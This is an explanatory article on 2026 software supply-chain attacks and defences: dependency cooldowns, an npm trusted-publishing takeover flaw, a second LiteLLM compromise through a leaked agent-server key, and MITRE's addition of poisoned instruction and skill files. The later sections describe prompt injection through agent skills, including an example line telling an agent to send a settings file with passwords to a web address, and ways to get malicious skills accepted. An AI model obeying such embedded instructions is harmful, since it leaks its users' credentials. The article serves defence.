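Waiting gives other people time to find the malware first. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases its three-day wait on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, in which most of the malicious versions were gone within hours. In September 2025, an attacker stole one maintainer's npm credentials and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. npm removed the malicious versions after about two hours. Datadog Security Labs calculates that even a 12-hour wait would have been enough to avoid the axios attack and an earlier one called s1ngularity.

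The wait covers more of the recent attacks than the other two rules do, for people who get their updates through Dependabot.

| Attack in 2026 | PyPI's 14-day rule | npm 12 | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | No effect on new versions | Does not apply | Avoids it |
| axios, March | Does not apply | Blocks the installation script | Avoids it |
| AntV, May | Does not apply | Blocks the scripts and the Git dependencies | Avoids it |
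| dforge-mcp, September | Does not apply | No effect, because the code ran later | Avoids it |

The default matters because few projects had chosen to wait. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 (9.2%) adopted a waiting period in the ten months after GitHub introduced the option in July 2025. Most of those that kept it chose seven days. Of the 75 adoptions with a purely security motive, 43 followed a warning from a program that checks project settings.

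Attackers can respond by keeping their malware inactive at first. A backdoor that does nothing for ten days may go unnoticed through a seven-day delay, unless a scanner recognises its code. GitHub also lists a compromised build system as an attack that waiting does little to stop, which is too pessimistic. The TanStack attacker used the project's own build system, and a researcher reported the packages within half an hour. The SolarWinds backdoor also came from a build system, but it stayed hidden for nearly nine months. A delay helps if someone detects the malware before the delay ends, however the malware got into the release.

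### The cost of waiting

Dependabot proposes security updates immediately to avoid delaying urgent fixes, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). It identifies them from published security advisories, so a fix that a developer releases without an advisory is delayed like any other update.

Attackers can also study a fix to find the vulnerability in the old version. LiteLLM says AI agents now let them do this before users have had time to upgrade. For the most severe vulnerabilities, it plans to give organisations the fix through a private registry before publishing it. Those organisations are exposed for less time, but everyone else unknowingly runs the vulnerable version while the fix is private.

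*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a different objection. It argues that users who wait treat everyone else as unpaid testers, and that waiting cannot work if everyone does it. If every user waited three days, nobody would be infected or notice anything until the fourth.

That is only partly right, because companies such as Socket scan new packages as they appear. But users, not scanners, raised the alarm over LiteLLM in March. If everyone waited, an attack that scanners miss would go undetected for longer and then reach everyone at the same time.

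The essay proposes an upload queue instead. The registry would hold each new version for a few days while scanners and volunteers examined it, then release it to the public. Debian already holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. A queue would protect people who never set up a delay, including someone who runs `pip install litellm` outside any project. It would also give maintainers time to notice a release they had not made. The registry would need people to judge requests for urgent exceptions, and the essay suggests charging companies for faster review. A queue is the better design because it does not depend on victims to reveal an attack, but neither npm nor PyPI has adopted one for all packages.

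### Abandoned repository names on npm

Trusted publishing depends on the registry identifying the right pipeline. In June, researchers at Bloom Security told GitHub that npm had been identifying pipelines by a name that could pass to a new owner. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) explains the flaw.

When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm stored the repository's name, such as fern-lab/ferntext. GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent number and includes both numbers in the OIDC token, but npm did not check them. If the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. An attacker could register it, add a workflow file with the expected name, and get permission to publish the package without stealing any credentials.

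Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package and counted more than 1,500 npm packages exposed to it. Together they had over a million downloads a month, so most were little used. Nobody knows whether an attacker had found the flaw first.

npm's check of the publisher's identity failed. Signing worked as designed, and a hijacked release would have had valid provenance naming the attacker's repository. Bloom advises users to check that the provenance names the project's proper repository, but they need to know that repository's current name. The attacker's repository has the same name as the abandoned one, so a user who compared the new release with an old one could find that the repository names match.

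GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. The first successful release now ties a package to the repository's permanent identity, and unused registrations expire after 48 hours. GitHub has not said whether the fix covers registrations that had already been used to publish. Maintainers can make sure they are covered by deleting and recreating any registration that names an old repository.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

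After the attack of March 2026, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the new safeguards, which included trusted publishing, signed container images and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. On 21 October an attacker nevertheless released a malicious version 1.107.0. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the sequence, with times in UTC:

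1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to a server that ran the company's AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the server and took a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. With it, the attacker ran workflows that stole the tokens of two engineers.
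3. On the morning of 21 October the attacker overrode the protection on the code and changed the release pipeline. It now took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a copy whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen.
4. At 11:39 the malicious version appeared on PyPI. The attacker had started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.
5. At 11:53 the attacker began deleting the records of the pipeline's runs.

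A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, and PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* cites a count by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads by then. Because the malware again ran whenever Python started, and pip is a Python program, LiteLLM told victims to delete the malicious files from the command line before using pip.

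Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported LiteLLM's early theory that the tokens had leaked through a server's logs. The company later traced them to the master key instead.

Revocation was the first control to fail. Finding the leak in May did not help because the key still worked. The agents' token then made the damage far worse because it had an owner's permissions, which a program that only proposes code changes does not need.

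The approval rule failed for another reason. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed it to let any two engineers release a version without the office laptop. Requiring two people protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but not against a thief who holds both engineers' tokens. The attacker had held the owner's token since 10 October but published only after the change, which suggests that the laptop rule had been an obstacle. It might not have remained one, since someone with an owner's powers might have been able to change the rule too.

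The signatures were again genuine. LiteLLM says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. But Help Net Security reports that the container image's build record listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm, not BerriAI/litellm. A system that accepted only images built from BerriAI/litellm would have rejected this one, although such a rule would not have stopped the TanStack attack. A three-day wait or a pinned digest would also have protected users.

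Since November LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key, but an attacker who controls the pipeline could still have it sign malware.

### MITRE adds instruction files to T1195.001

The attack on LiteLLM went through a server for AI agents, but its victims still received ordinary malicious code. Attackers can also target what an agent reads. MITRE added this to T1195.001 in version 2.0 of the entry, last modified on 3 November 2026. The new text covers two kinds of file:

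- **Project configuration files.** A file such as tasks.json tells a code editor which commands to run for a project. It can run a command as soon as a developer opens or builds the project.
- **Skill files.** A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular job, with a main file called SKILL.md. An agent loads it when it needs it and acts on it with whatever permissions the agent has.

The AntV malware had already used the first route when it added start-up commands to the settings of VS Code and Claude Code. For skills, MITRE cites a February 2026 Trend Micro report that malicious skills for the agent OpenClaw distributed a program for stealing data from Macs. The entry does not yet link any of the attackers or malware in its list of examples to a poisoned skill file.

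A skill can carry an attack because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Suppose a developer installs a skill that tells an agent how to clean up a dataset. One line tells the agent to first copy the project's settings file into a "diagnostic report" and send it to a web address. A person might find this line suspicious, but an agent that can open files and use the internet may simply follow it, and the settings file may contain passwords. The free-rider essay calls markdown, the text format of most skills, "an executable file format" for this reason. Pickled model files can also run commands, but they use a fixed set of instructions that a scanner can look for.

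MITRE warns that these files may pass "signature-based scanning". Here, a signature is a pattern found in known malware, such as a sequence of bytes from a particular virus, rather than a digital signature. Pattern matching works poorly on fern-tidy because an attacker can word the harmful line in many ways or write it in another language. Legitimate skills may also contain similar lines. For example, a skill that publishes a website has to include instructions for finding a password.

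The entry describes three ways to get a malicious skill accepted. An attacker can give it a harmless-sounding name or one similar to a popular skill's name. An attacker can also upload a faithful copy of a genuine skill and change its contents once many people have installed it. Finally, an attacker can put the harmful instructions in a second document that SKILL.md mentions, so that a reviewer who reads only the main file misses them.

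MITRE's detection advice does not yet reflect the new text. DET0009, the strategy for T1195.001, still relies on signs such as command shells and unfamiliar connections. A coding agent normally runs commands and contacts new addresses, so a poisoned skill may be hard to distinguish from a useful one.

### What a pinned digest does for a skill

When a developer first reviews fern-tidy, a tool can record the digest of every file in the folder and refuse to load the skill if any digest changes. Whether this stops an attack depends on the attacker's method.

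| What the attacker does | Does the recorded digest expose it? |
|---|---|
| Changes SKILL.md after the skill becomes popular | Yes |
| Changes the second document | Yes, if the tool recorded the whole folder and not just SKILL.md |
| Puts the harmful line in the first version | No, because the digest records the harmful version |
| Tells the agent to read a web page and later changes the page | No, because the page is not in the folder |
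| Publishes a skill under a similar name | No, if the developer has never installed the genuine one |

The digest therefore works well against an attacker who waits for a skill to become popular before changing it. When the check fails, the developer can compare the two versions line by line. Most skills are short and in plain language, so this is easier than finding one bad line in 99 KB of JavaScript, as in the dforge-mcp attack. The digest does not help a developer who accepts every new version without reading it.

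Instructions that the agent fetches while it works are the most serious gap. A harmless-looking line such as "follow the current formatting rules on this page" lets whoever owns the page direct the agent. A company can forbid such lines, or require the skill to include a copy of the page so that the digest covers it. If the skill needs live information, the company can only limit what the agent may do, for example by blocking its access to passwords and unknown addresses.

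Someone needs to review the first version of an instruction file. The free-rider essay is by someone who is building a public store of instructions for agents and plans to have every upload reviewed twice, once by moderators and once by the owner of the agent that wrote it. The owner's review is meant to catch any of the owner's passwords that the agent included by accident.

### Lockfiles and bills of materials for agents

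Someone has to keep the digests, but people may not know what their agents have installed. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, mostly without review. Bloom sells security products and drew the estimate from a few dozen organisations, but even far fewer packages would be too many to track by hand.

SkillFortify, a tool for securing agent skills, uses a lockfile and a bill of materials, as ordinary software does. A lockfile for skills records the version and digest of each skill, just as a package lockfile does for packages. If fern-tidy relies on another skill, the lockfile has to include that skill too, or it leaves the kind of gap that affected users of trivy-action.

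A bill of materials for agents would help a company find every agent that uses a malicious skill, much as one for models could support a recall. Proposed versions extend the lists that researchers have designed for models. To be useful in an investigation, the list would have to cover at least each agent's model, standing instructions, skills, tools and permissions. Permissions matter because a poisoned skill does far more harm through an agent that can read passwords than through one that can only edit text.

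The company has no files to hash for rented models and remote tools, so the list can include only a name, a provider and a date for each. From these, an investigator would know whom to ask but not what the agent was running.
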